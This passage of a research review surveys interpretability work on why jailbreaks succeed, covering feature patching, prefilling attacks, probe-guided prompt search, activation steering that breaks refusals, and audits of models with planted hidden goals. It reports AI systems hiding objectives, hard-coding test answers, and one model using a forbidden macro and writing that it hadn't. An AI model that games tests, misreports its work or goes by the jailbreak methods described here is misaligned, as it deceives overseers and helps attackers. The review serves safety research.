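Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, look for evidence of this last kind. Their method, LOCA, needs a request that the model refuses, a jailbreak that gets an answer to the same request, and a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction in the residual stream, and researchers label the feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

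LOCA works at one layer at a time:

1. It runs both prompts and records the residual stream at every token, along with the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply.
2. It matches the tokens of the two prompts. The jailbreak is usually longer, so LOCA repeats tokens of the plain request until the lengths agree. The special tokens after the request are the same in both prompts and match one to one.
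3. For every token and every feature, it estimates how far a patch would move the jailbreak's first-token probabilities towards those of the refusal.
4. It makes the most promising patch, which gives one feature at one token the strength it had in the refused request.
5. It recalculates all the estimates with that patch in place and repeats the process until the refusal returns, or up to a limit of 20 patches.

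The distance between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = sum over tokens *t* of *p*ₒ(*t*) × log[*p*ₒ(*t*) / *p*ⱼ(*t*)],

where *p*ₒ belongs to the original request and *p*ⱼ to the jailbreak. It is zero when the two agree. Trying every possible patch would take far too long, so LOCA uses a first-order estimate, which assumes that *D* keeps changing at its current rate:

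estimated change in *D* = (*g* · *v*) × ((*o* − *j*) · *v*).

Here *j* is the residual stream at a token of the jailbreak, *o* is the stream at the matching token of the refused request, and *v* is the feature's direction, with length 1. The gradient *g* gives the rate at which *D* changes with each number in *j*. The first bracket is therefore the effect of a small step along the feature, and the second is the size of the step. The patch itself is

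new *j* = *j* + ((*o* − *j*) · *v*) × *v*.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, with *j* = (1, 3), *o* = (4, 2) and *g* = (−0.5, 0.2). The estimate for a feature along the first number is −0.5 × (4 − 1) = −1.5, and the estimate for one along the second is 0.2 × (2 − 3) = −0.2. LOCA picks the first feature, and the stream becomes (4, 3).

Recalculating matters because patches interact, so two features may each look useful when only one is needed. On Llama, the estimated and actual changes in *D* had a correlation of 0.81 over 28,000 patches, and the errors were largest in the earliest layer tested.

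### About six changes on Llama

Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' collection. They kept pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak.

| Model | Eligible pairs | Where refusal returned | Average patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | Early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 438 (140 tested) | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 222 | Layer 22 | 10 |
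| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | By about layer 10 | 12 |

The caption to the main results for Llama and Gemma-3 gives 50 jailbreak requests, but the text gives different counts, so the exact sample behind these averages is unclear.

Two earlier methods, which average their estimates over all tokens and choose every patch at once, often failed to restore the refusal even after 20 patches. Kumar and Ahuja tested versions of LOCA with the same limitations on Gemma-2, and these also did worse than the full method. The comparison somewhat favours LOCA, because the earlier methods had a different purpose and LOCA directly optimises the first-token probabilities used to score all three. Still, six changes to single features is a very small edit compared with that of Arditi and colleagues, who steered the residual stream at every token of the prompt.

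### A persona under the microscope

In one case study, a persona prompt told Llama it was in a special developer mode and got it to answer a request about buying firearms illegally. Two patches at layer 11 restored the refusal. The first, applied at the template token that introduces the assistant's reply, strengthened a feature that is active after harmful requests. The second, applied at a punctuation mark in the prompt, weakened a feature for requests to write code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the persona suppressed a signal of harm and made the request look like harmless programming.

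This explanation is readable and testable. If the words about developers activate the code feature, renaming the mode should weaken the attack. The case study doesn't include this test.

At layer 3, it took five patches to make the model refuse, and they were much harder to interpret. They control the model's behaviour in this case but hardly explain it. The patches weakened features for generic text, for newsletters and website cookies, and for sentences about chemical companies. The last patch strengthened a feature that is most active after harmless questions, which ought to make a refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

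The location of the patches changed more regularly with depth. At layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly selected tokens in the user's request. At layer 7 it did not strongly favour any location, and by layer 15 it favoured the template tokens after the request. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations at those tokens reflect whether the model will refuse. Kumar and Ahuja also report a shift from words to punctuation in the middle layers. This is partly the same result, because they count every template token as punctuation, but punctuation inside the request also continued to matter.

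### Reading harm without restoring refusal

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) shows that reading a model's internal state can be much easier than using it to control the model's behavior. The paper examines prefilling, an attack in which someone writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. With an agreeable opening, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B went from refusing every harmful request to refusing 3 percent of them.

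Kwon trained a probe to detect harm from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Used as a monitor, it flagged every harmful prompt under attack and no ordinary harmless ones. However, activations in these models depend only on the current token and earlier ones, so words placed in the reply can't alter the probe's input. As Kwon points out, the probe therefore only has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to catch the attack.

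The perfect score also holds only for requests like those in the training data. The probe's average score was 0.97 on harmful prompts of that kind but 0.49 on unsafe prompts with different wording. It wrongly flagged 12 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and this rose to 64 percent after it was trained on a wider mix of harmful requests.

Steering along the same harm direction worked badly. The best setting brought refusal of harmful requests back to 83 percent, but the model also refused 40 percent of harmless ones. When Kwon added the direction only to the tokens of the reply, the model refused 48 percent of harmful requests and 12 percent of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size restored 14 percent of refusals, so part of the effect came simply from disturbing the model.

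Another control cast more doubt on the harm-signal explanation. When Kwon replaced the entire residual stream at the start of the reply with its average for harmful requests, every refusal returned. Using the average for harmless requests also restored every refusal, so any change that disrupted the forced opening's effect seems to have been enough. Without the second test, the first would have looked like strong evidence for a harm signal.

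A more specific edit did better. Kwon averaged the difference between activations early in a normal refusal and those early in an attacked reply, then added this average to the first half of new attacked replies. Refusal rose to 74 percent, compared with none for a random vector of the same size, while refusal of harmless requests rose only from 12 to 18 percent. Kwon's conclusion that no single direction gives clean control over refusal seems too broad, because the average difference is itself a single vector. The result evidently depends heavily on which vector a researcher adds and where.

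Kwon also tested the effect of the forced opening by stopping the early part of the reply from attending to it. This raised refusal from 3 to 24 percent, compared with 1 percent when Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other tokens. In a version of the model without safety training, the same intervention reduced harmful content from 64 to 25 percent of replies. That version had no trained refusals to restore, so the opening must work largely through the general tendency to continue a text in the way it began. Wei and colleagues had proposed this mechanism when they described competing objectives.

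### What LOCA takes for granted

Kwon's control with harmless requests would also be useful for LOCA. Kumar and Ahuja compare their patches with patches chosen by other methods, but not with the same number of patches taken from a harmless request. Their search also takes the patch that looks best at each step, so the set of changes it finds is small but not necessarily the smallest.

LOCA uses the first token of the reply as a proxy for refusal. This works poorly when the harmful answer begins with the same word as the refusal, as it did for 102 of 1,018 jailbreaks on Llama. In the password example, the assistant might refuse with "I can't share that" and answer a request for three numbered poems with "I. The heron stands in the reeds". Both begin with "I", so *D* is small and LOCA has almost nothing to correct. The problem mostly affects a few kinds of jailbreak, which makes it predictable.

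A reply can also start like a refusal and then comply. Kumar and Ahuja had an automated judge read complete replies for 50 Llama cases, and LOCA prevented more harmful answers than the earlier methods. But they ran this check after all 20 patches, so it doesn't confirm that six or eight are enough.

LOCA worked about as well when the researchers matched the tokens of the two requests at random. They suspect that most tokens of a refused request carry a similar safety signal, so nearly any of them can supply the patch. If so, LOCA can show where in the jailbreak a signal is missing, but not which token of the original request normally provides it.

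### Are dictionary features the right units?

An explanation in terms of features can be no better than the dictionary the features come from. Kumar and Ahuja attribute many of their difficulties at layer 3 to sparse autoencoders. They also found Llama much easier to interpret than Gemma-2, probably because the training data for Llama's dictionary included conversations.

Deleting a feature is one way to test whether a model uses it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* for features that respond to a single word and its variants. Because such a feature is simple, we can predict that deleting it will make the model less likely to produce that word. The predicted drop was statistically significant in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across several models and dictionaries.

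The damage didn't always last. With LlamaScope, a public set of dictionaries, the word returned to within twice its earlier rank among the model's predictions 96 to 98 percent of the time, which suggests that other features made up for the loss. With GemmaScope dictionaries on two Gemma-2 models, it did so 62 to 71 percent of the time. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how developers train the dictionaries. But they tested LlamaScope on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B and the other dictionaries on Gemma models, so the models may account for some of the difference.

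These figures don't apply directly to LOCA, which used a different Llama dictionary, but they are a reason to repeat a LOCA explanation with a second dictionary. If the second dictionary has no counterpart to the code feature in the persona case, the explanation of that jailbreak partly reflects the choice of dictionary.

### The case for neurons

Some researchers think that the dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders are often unnecessary. A neuron here is a unit inside an MLP that computes one number and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several of them in overlapping combinations.

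*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. It also used neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a behaviour.

In October, Cammarata made a much broader argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7 percent have two related ones, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Apparent mixtures often arise because a neuron comes to detect more things during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts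 as a single function.

The essay drew both enthusiasm and doubt. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, cites Chris Potts of Stanford, who considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also from Goodfire, followed with measurements in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations in a Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge could distinguish passages that a neuron would respond to from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

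In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of the Anthropic Fellows Program studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one Llama neuron adds "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

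*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons as safety tools. Neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Kwon had found the opposite for a harm direction, which was excellent for detection but poor for control. A unit that works well for one purpose may therefore be mediocre for the other.

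### Readable parts and short explanations

An explanation can still be long when its neurons are easy to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts.

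These figures suggest that a list of the neurons behind one jailbreak could be long, even if someone can label each one. Refusal could still have a small explanation, because predicting arbitrary text draws on everything a model knows, whereas a single refusal may depend on much less.

Dictionaries could still be useful for LOCA even if Cammarata is right that neurons are clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the need to compress information is much greater in the residual stream than in the MLPs, and expects superposition there. LOCA patches the residual stream, so its features may be sensible units.

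Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole models, and its main concerns now include finding the root causes of particular unwanted behaviours (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Researchers could compare dictionary features with neurons for that purpose by running a search like LOCA on the same jailbreaks with each kind of unit. The better explanation would be the one that more often predicts which change to the prompt makes the attack fail.

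## Can knowledge of a model's internals help find new failures?

LOCA and the patching experiments start from a known jailbreak. Red teams also want to find unknown failures, and there is much less evidence that internal analysis helps with that. Internal signals can speed up a search for prompts, and editing activations can reveal behavior that refusals hide. But when researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask an auditor to find it, well-designed prompting has usually done at least as well as tools that read activations.

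### A probe as the score in a search

AutoDAN, the genetic search, keeps the prompts that make an agreeable opening most likely, and it has to run every candidate through the whole model to find out. Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, replaced that score with a probe that predicts refusal from the activations at an intermediate layer:

score(*x*) = −*P*(refusal | *h*(*x*)).

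Here *h*(*x*) is the residual stream at that layer, at the last token of the prompt *x*. Most candidates now need to pass through only part of the model. The model still writes full replies to the best candidates in each round, and a judge checks those replies.

The researchers tried both searches on 100 harmful requests, using probes at several layers. The ranges in the table cover all of these probes.

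| Model | Starting template alone | AutoDAN | Search with a probe | Seconds per iteration, AutoDAN | Seconds per iteration, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34% | 100% | 92–100% | 0.69 | 0.32–0.58 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 4% | 87% | 82–96% | 0.80 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0% | 89% | 28–82% | 17.4 | 1.5–8.2 |

On the largest model, the best probe came within seven percentage points of AutoDAN's success rate and took 72 percent less time per iteration. The time saved over a whole attack is less certain, because the number of iterations AutoDAN needs varies widely.

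To check whether the probe was guiding the search, the researchers reversed it, so that the search favoured prompts the probe scored as most likely to be refused. This hardly mattered on the two small models, where the reversed search still succeeded on 90 to 99 percent of requests with Llama and 89 to 92 percent with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. On these models, repeatedly swapping in synonyms seems to have been enough without the probe's help.

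On the 27-billion-parameter model, the search succeeded on about 30 percent of requests with a probe at the earliest layer and about 80 percent with one somewhat deeper. The rest of the search was the same, so the probe's score must have affected the result. Collu and colleagues conclude that probes help more on larger models, but they tested only one larger model. They also found that probes at different layers classified prompts about equally well, so a tester couldn't have used accuracy to pick the most useful layer.

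The probe made a known kind of attack faster to find, which is useful to a tester, but it didn't discover a new kind, because all of the prompts are rewordings of a handwritten template. On the 4-billion-parameter model, one version of the probe broke 96 requests and AutoDAN broke 87, so the probe must have broken at least nine that AutoDAN missed. But the same probe in reverse broke 89, which suggests that luck played a part. Prompts found with a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model also transferred better to the 4-billion-parameter one than AutoDAN's did (up to 50 percent, compared with 27).

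### Editing activations instead of prompts

A tester with the weights can also change the model's activations instead of the prompt. In *Breaking Bad*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) did this to eight open models. They used two published methods to find a vector that makes a model more likely to comply. Universal steering learns the vector from labelled examples and adds it at every layer. Representation engineering compares pairs of contrasting prompts, takes the main direction in which they differ, and adds it only at the layers that seem to matter most.

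If the push is too weak, the model still refuses, and if it is too strong, the model produces gibberish. For each model, the researchers looked for the strength that gave the most compliant answers to ten harmful requests, then tested it on 100 others. A language model judged the replies.

| Model | Compliance with universal steering | Compliance with representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 57% |
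| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi4-3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi4-14B | 55% | 0% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe GPT-oss-120B as robust because it went from refusing to producing gibberish, with no useful steering strength in between. That conclusion calls for caution, since a third method might work on the model. A tester who had used only representation engineering would have called Phi4-14B safe, and one who had used only universal steering would have called Phi4-3.8B safe.

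The high rates also need careful interpretation, because they measure how often a model stops refusing, not how much knowledge it has. For example, the judge counted as compliance a reply that explained how to counterfeit money by telling the user, in effect, to use a fake bill.

### States that no prompt may reach

The central objection to these audits is that users send text and can't add vectors. If *h*(*x*) stands for the activations that a prompt *x* produces, steering creates the state

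*h*(*x*) + *αv*,

where *v* is the vector and *α* the strength. A user can reach that state only if some other prompt *x*′ produces it. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, while *α* can take any value, so hardly any steered state will match a prompt exactly. A near match might be enough to produce the same behaviour, but nothing guarantees that one exists. Steering may make an assistant reveal *heron* even though no message from a customer could.

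How much this matters depends on what the attacker can access. The former employee who kept a copy of the assistant can add the vector too, as can anyone with an open model, so the audit tests a real attack in those cases. A successful edit doesn't prove that the assistant is vulnerable to a customer who can only type messages.

Steering can still reveal hidden capability. If the steered assistant prints a password too random to guess, it had the information, and only its tendency to refuse prevented disclosure. This gives a lower bound on what the assistant could reveal but no upper bound, because steering can damage the ability it is meant to expose, and better steering might bring out more.

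If an edit that weakens one internal signal makes the assistant leak, testers can also search for prompts that weaken the same signal. Arditi and colleagues' garbled string, which suppressed the refusal direction in a small model, shows that text can sometimes do this. Collu and colleagues use a probe to guide a similar search. If a long search fails, there may be no prompt that produces the steered state, though the failure doesn't prove this.

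### A game with a planted flaw

Real failures are a poor test of how well a method finds failures, because nobody knows how many are left to find. Researchers can instead train a known flaw into a model and ask auditors who don't know what the flaw is to find it.

Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

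*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the flaw was trained into the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model was first trained on invented documents about a nonexistent research paper. The paper supposedly listed 52 mistaken preferences shared by reward models, the systems that score answers during training. These included favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An auditor who noticed that the model added chocolate to recipes still had to work out that it did so to get higher scores from a faulty scoring system.

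Three successes out of four don't show how much the internals contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success on this model in earlier work relied crucially on access to its training data. They repeated the audit with AI agents and a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation *h* in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description *z*. Training reduces the average of

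‖*h* − rebuilt(*z*)‖²,

so a description earns a better score the more of the activation it preserves. The descriptions are easy to read, but they often contain false details, and the researchers recommend relying on themes that recur across several tokens.

Agents with this tool identified the root cause without any training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the audit. But when agents could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the invented paper almost at once, and the descriptions added nothing. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents found.

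The researchers also had an advantage that a real auditor wouldn't have, because they read activations at a layer where earlier work had already located a signal for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not their common cause. Someone looking for an unknown flaw would have to try many layers or guess which one to use.

### White-box tools and plain prompting

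Testing tools on a single planted flaw can't establish which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 flaws. Some versions flatter the user, some invent citations, and some secretly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the flaw.

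| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and replies continued from many chosen openings | 51.6% |
| Chat and many messages written by the model in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, but they need more control over its input than an ordinary chat window allows. With each tool, a second language model wrote a wide range of inputs for the agent. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

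Tools that use the internals gave mixed results. They helped most on models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where the average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three to four points. Steering towards honesty did particularly badly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool, including prompting, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

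Internal access sometimes made a clear difference. With ordinary chat, the agent found one model's hostility to AI regulation in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight runs by noticing features related to regulation and asking about them. But having the model continue replies from varied openings worked in 15 runs.

Some of the shortfall came from the agent. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the same evidence.

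### When a model won't explain itself

One argument for looking inside a model is that the model's explanation of its own behavior may be false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this argument by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions based on hidden rules. For example, a model might approve a request only when oversight is low and logging is off, ignoring the other eight facts in the prompt. A third of the models were trained to explain their rule truthfully, a third were trained to explain it falsely, and a third were not trained to explain themselves.

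An auditing system then saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others. The table shows how often it was right.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training to explain | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
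| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful. When they weren't, relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact influenced the decision, added about four points. The gain is modest, since each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows the influence of one feature on another, gave no reliable benefit.

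Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool measures. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained more than half of the variation in the relevance scores, but about 2 percent or less of the variation in sparse autoencoder features. Some of the weaker tools mainly reflected which facts were in the prompt, and the auditor could already see those.

They also derived a limit on how much any internal tool can add:

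gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2).

*I* is the information, measured in nats, that the tool's output provides about the model's decisions beyond what the auditor already knows. If *I* is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If asking the model has already revealed the rule, *I* is zero and even a perfect tool can't help. To show a benefit from internal access, a study therefore needs a strong prompting baseline. Otherwise, the tool may only have revealed what the auditor could have learned by asking the model better questions.

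### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw can be easier to find than a natural one, and the difficulty depends on how researchers planted it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the more often a model put its planted bias into words, the more often an auditor found the bias by prompting (a correlation of 0.79). The paper's checks on how well the planting had worked also predicted how much internal tools revealed, so a tool's success rate on such models partly reflects how the flaw was planted.

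*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools for examining a model's internals on odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had evidently caused it.

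The researchers collected well over a thousand cases like this for each of two models. They gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools improved the predictions on either model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the tools shifted the score for Gemma by between −0.012 and +0.004 in every setting the researchers tried.

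Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the contrast with planted flaws. Narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word nobody has mentioned, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. A natural mistake usually comes from something already in the prompt. The tools generally picked up both the parameter names and the wrong range, but almost never connected them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated the cause outright for only 0.6 percent of the changes that mattered.

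This experiment is about explaining behaviour that somebody has already noticed, so it doesn't directly measure discovery. It also excluded steering and patching, because an agent that could change the model could come close to running the test instead of predicting its result. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that success on planted flaws will carry over to natural ones.

### What developers have found before release

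There are few publicly documented cases in which internal analysis exposed a harmful behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. Anthropic has published several findings from its audits, but most concern the reasons for behaviour that testers could already see.

Two examples come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to find that the model had begun to treat the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led them to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In the second, the model ignored a calculator that the testers had rigged, because it had already worked out the right answer itself.

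Karvonen and colleagues examined how much the tool had contributed. They described these two behaviours and two others from the same work to older Claude models, without revealing the causes, and asked for five hypotheses. For each behaviour, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses at least 60 percent of the time. The internal evidence may still have helped an auditor choose between hypotheses, but the auditor could probably have thought of them without that evidence.

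Unspoken awareness of being tested is a better candidate for something ordinary tests miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's replies and checked whether any of the descriptions mentioned a test. On ten of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 percent of the replies, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. For comparison, they flagged 4 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool. The share generally fell when they made the questions more realistic, as it should if the measure tracks real suspicion. They warn that the measure isn't calibrated, and on a test involving blackmail it detected less awareness than the model expressed openly. They found a weakness in the tests, which may or may not hide unsafe behaviour.

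Later audits produced similar evidence about intent. In one task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader, although its written output contained no such reasoning. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card's alignment chapter, describes a broader pattern in which signs of concealment and rule-breaking regularly appeared in the activations during forbidden actions, even when they were absent from the written reasoning. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 likewise reports that the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. The macro was visible to anyone who read the script, but the internal analysis helped to distinguish a deliberate violation from a mistake, which can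 change what a developer decides to fix.

According to the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators with internal tools reviewed transcripts from automated audits, and a judge concluded that in 43 percent of them the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell whether the model would act worse, better or much the same when it believes that nobody is testing it.

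## What would red-teaming based on mechanisms require?

Red-teaming based on mechanisms would require explaining a failure in terms of the model's internal computation, then using that explanation to predict and repair failures that nobody has tested for yet. Researchers have carried out most of these steps separately, usually on small open models, but have rarely applied all of them to the same failure.

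### The requirements

A tester first needs access to the model's internals to use probes, patches and gradients. It also helps to study the model separately from the filters around it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that someone who sees only outputs can't do this. If a commercial assistant withholds a password, an outsider may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the reply.

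The tester should write down the proposed mechanism before testing it, because it is easy to find a pattern afterwards. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT. The sentences that most activated one neuron seemed to share a theme, but the theme vanished when the researchers used a different set of texts. Even careful explanations may need revision. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers explained in 2023 how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A second team replaced that explanation in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Researchers still often accept an explanation because it seems plausible.

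A mechanism should also predict how a model will respond to prompts that weren't used to find it. Otherwise it adds little to a list of known jailbreaks. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the components the researchers identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Jailbreak studies seldom test such predictions, and Kumar and Ahuja's case study of a persona prompt didn't.

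Next, the tester has to change the suspected signal and see whether the refusal returns, while checking that the model still answers harmless requests. One successful check isn't enough. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that steering vectors often work less well on related but different inputs, and they warn that no error message appears when a vector stops working.

If the tester found the weakness by editing activations, someone still has to find a prompt that triggers it. Researchers have no general method for this, and such a prompt may not exist. Casper and colleagues argue that internal edits can expose failures that are hard to reach through text. They also argue that a model that withstands these edits is likely to withstand hostile inputs, but the results they cite for this come from vision models.

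Tools need testing on planted flaws to measure how often they find a flaw that exists and how often they report one that doesn't. Kaur asks this of any red-teaming procedure. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of this kind, comparing ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. However, a tool that succeeds on planted flaws may not succeed on natural ones.

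Finally, the developer has to repair the fault, and testers have to attack the repaired model with the repair in mind. The published tests of HARC, which ties refusal to the harm signal, included no such attack. Barez and colleagues describe research suggesting that safety training often suppresses a capability without removing it, so that later training on unrelated tasks can bring it back. But in a 2026 experiment they cite, O'Brien and colleagues filtered material on biological threats out of a model's original training data, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on such material. This remedy requires training a model from scratch, however, and it wouldn't protect a password the company puts in the system prompt.

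### A worked report

Suppose a red team has full access to the company's assistant. The company replaces *heron* with a new random string for every attempt, so that a script can reliably detect leaks. The numbers in this example are invented.

The team finds a template in which a butler at a castle dinner party reads out a guest list. The assistant puts the password in the list in 24 of 40 attempts. It never reveals the password when asked plainly, so the template causes the leak. Inside the same template, it gives the shop's opening hours correctly in 39 of 40 attempts, so it can follow the template.

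The team proposes a mechanism like the one Chowdhury and colleagues suspected in role-play prompts. Under this mechanism, the assistant detects the request for a secret, but the instruction to reply in a fixed format weakens that signal before the reply begins. A rival explanation is that the story makes the request seem fictional.

Before testing, the team writes four new wrappers and records what each explanation implies. It will count a result of 12 or more leaks in 40 attempts as a leak, four or fewer as a refusal, and anything in between as undecided.

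| New wrapper | If the format is the cause | If the story is the cause | Leaks in 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story about a ship, reply as a logbook | Leak | Leak | 25 |
| Story about a ship, reply in any form | Refusal | Leak | 3 |
| No story, reply as a packing list | Leak | Refusal | 21 |
| Long text about gardening, reply in any form | Refusal | Refusal | 0 |

The logbook prompt combines a story with a format, so either could explain its leak. Testing the ship story without a format and the packing list without a story separates the two explanations, and both results favour the format. The packing list is also a new failure, and because it involves no role-play, an ordinary customer who wants a tidy list might cause the leak by accident.

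The team has so far used only prompts, so it now tests the internal part of the mechanism. It subtracts the average activations for plain harmless questions from those for plain requests for the password. When the team adds the wrappers, about 80 percent of this difference remains at the request's tokens, but only 15 percent remains just before the reply. The team then restores the missing part at that position in 50 new wrapped requests that leaked the password and in 50 wrapped harmless questions. It sets the model to always give the same reply to the same prompt.

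| Change just before the reply | Password requests refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Restore the missing signal | 41 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 4 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Add a vector of the same size taken from harmless questions | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

The last two rows show that an arbitrary disturbance isn't enough. One of Kwon's experiments failed this kind of check. Nine requests still leak after the signal is repaired, so the mechanism explains most of these failures but not all.

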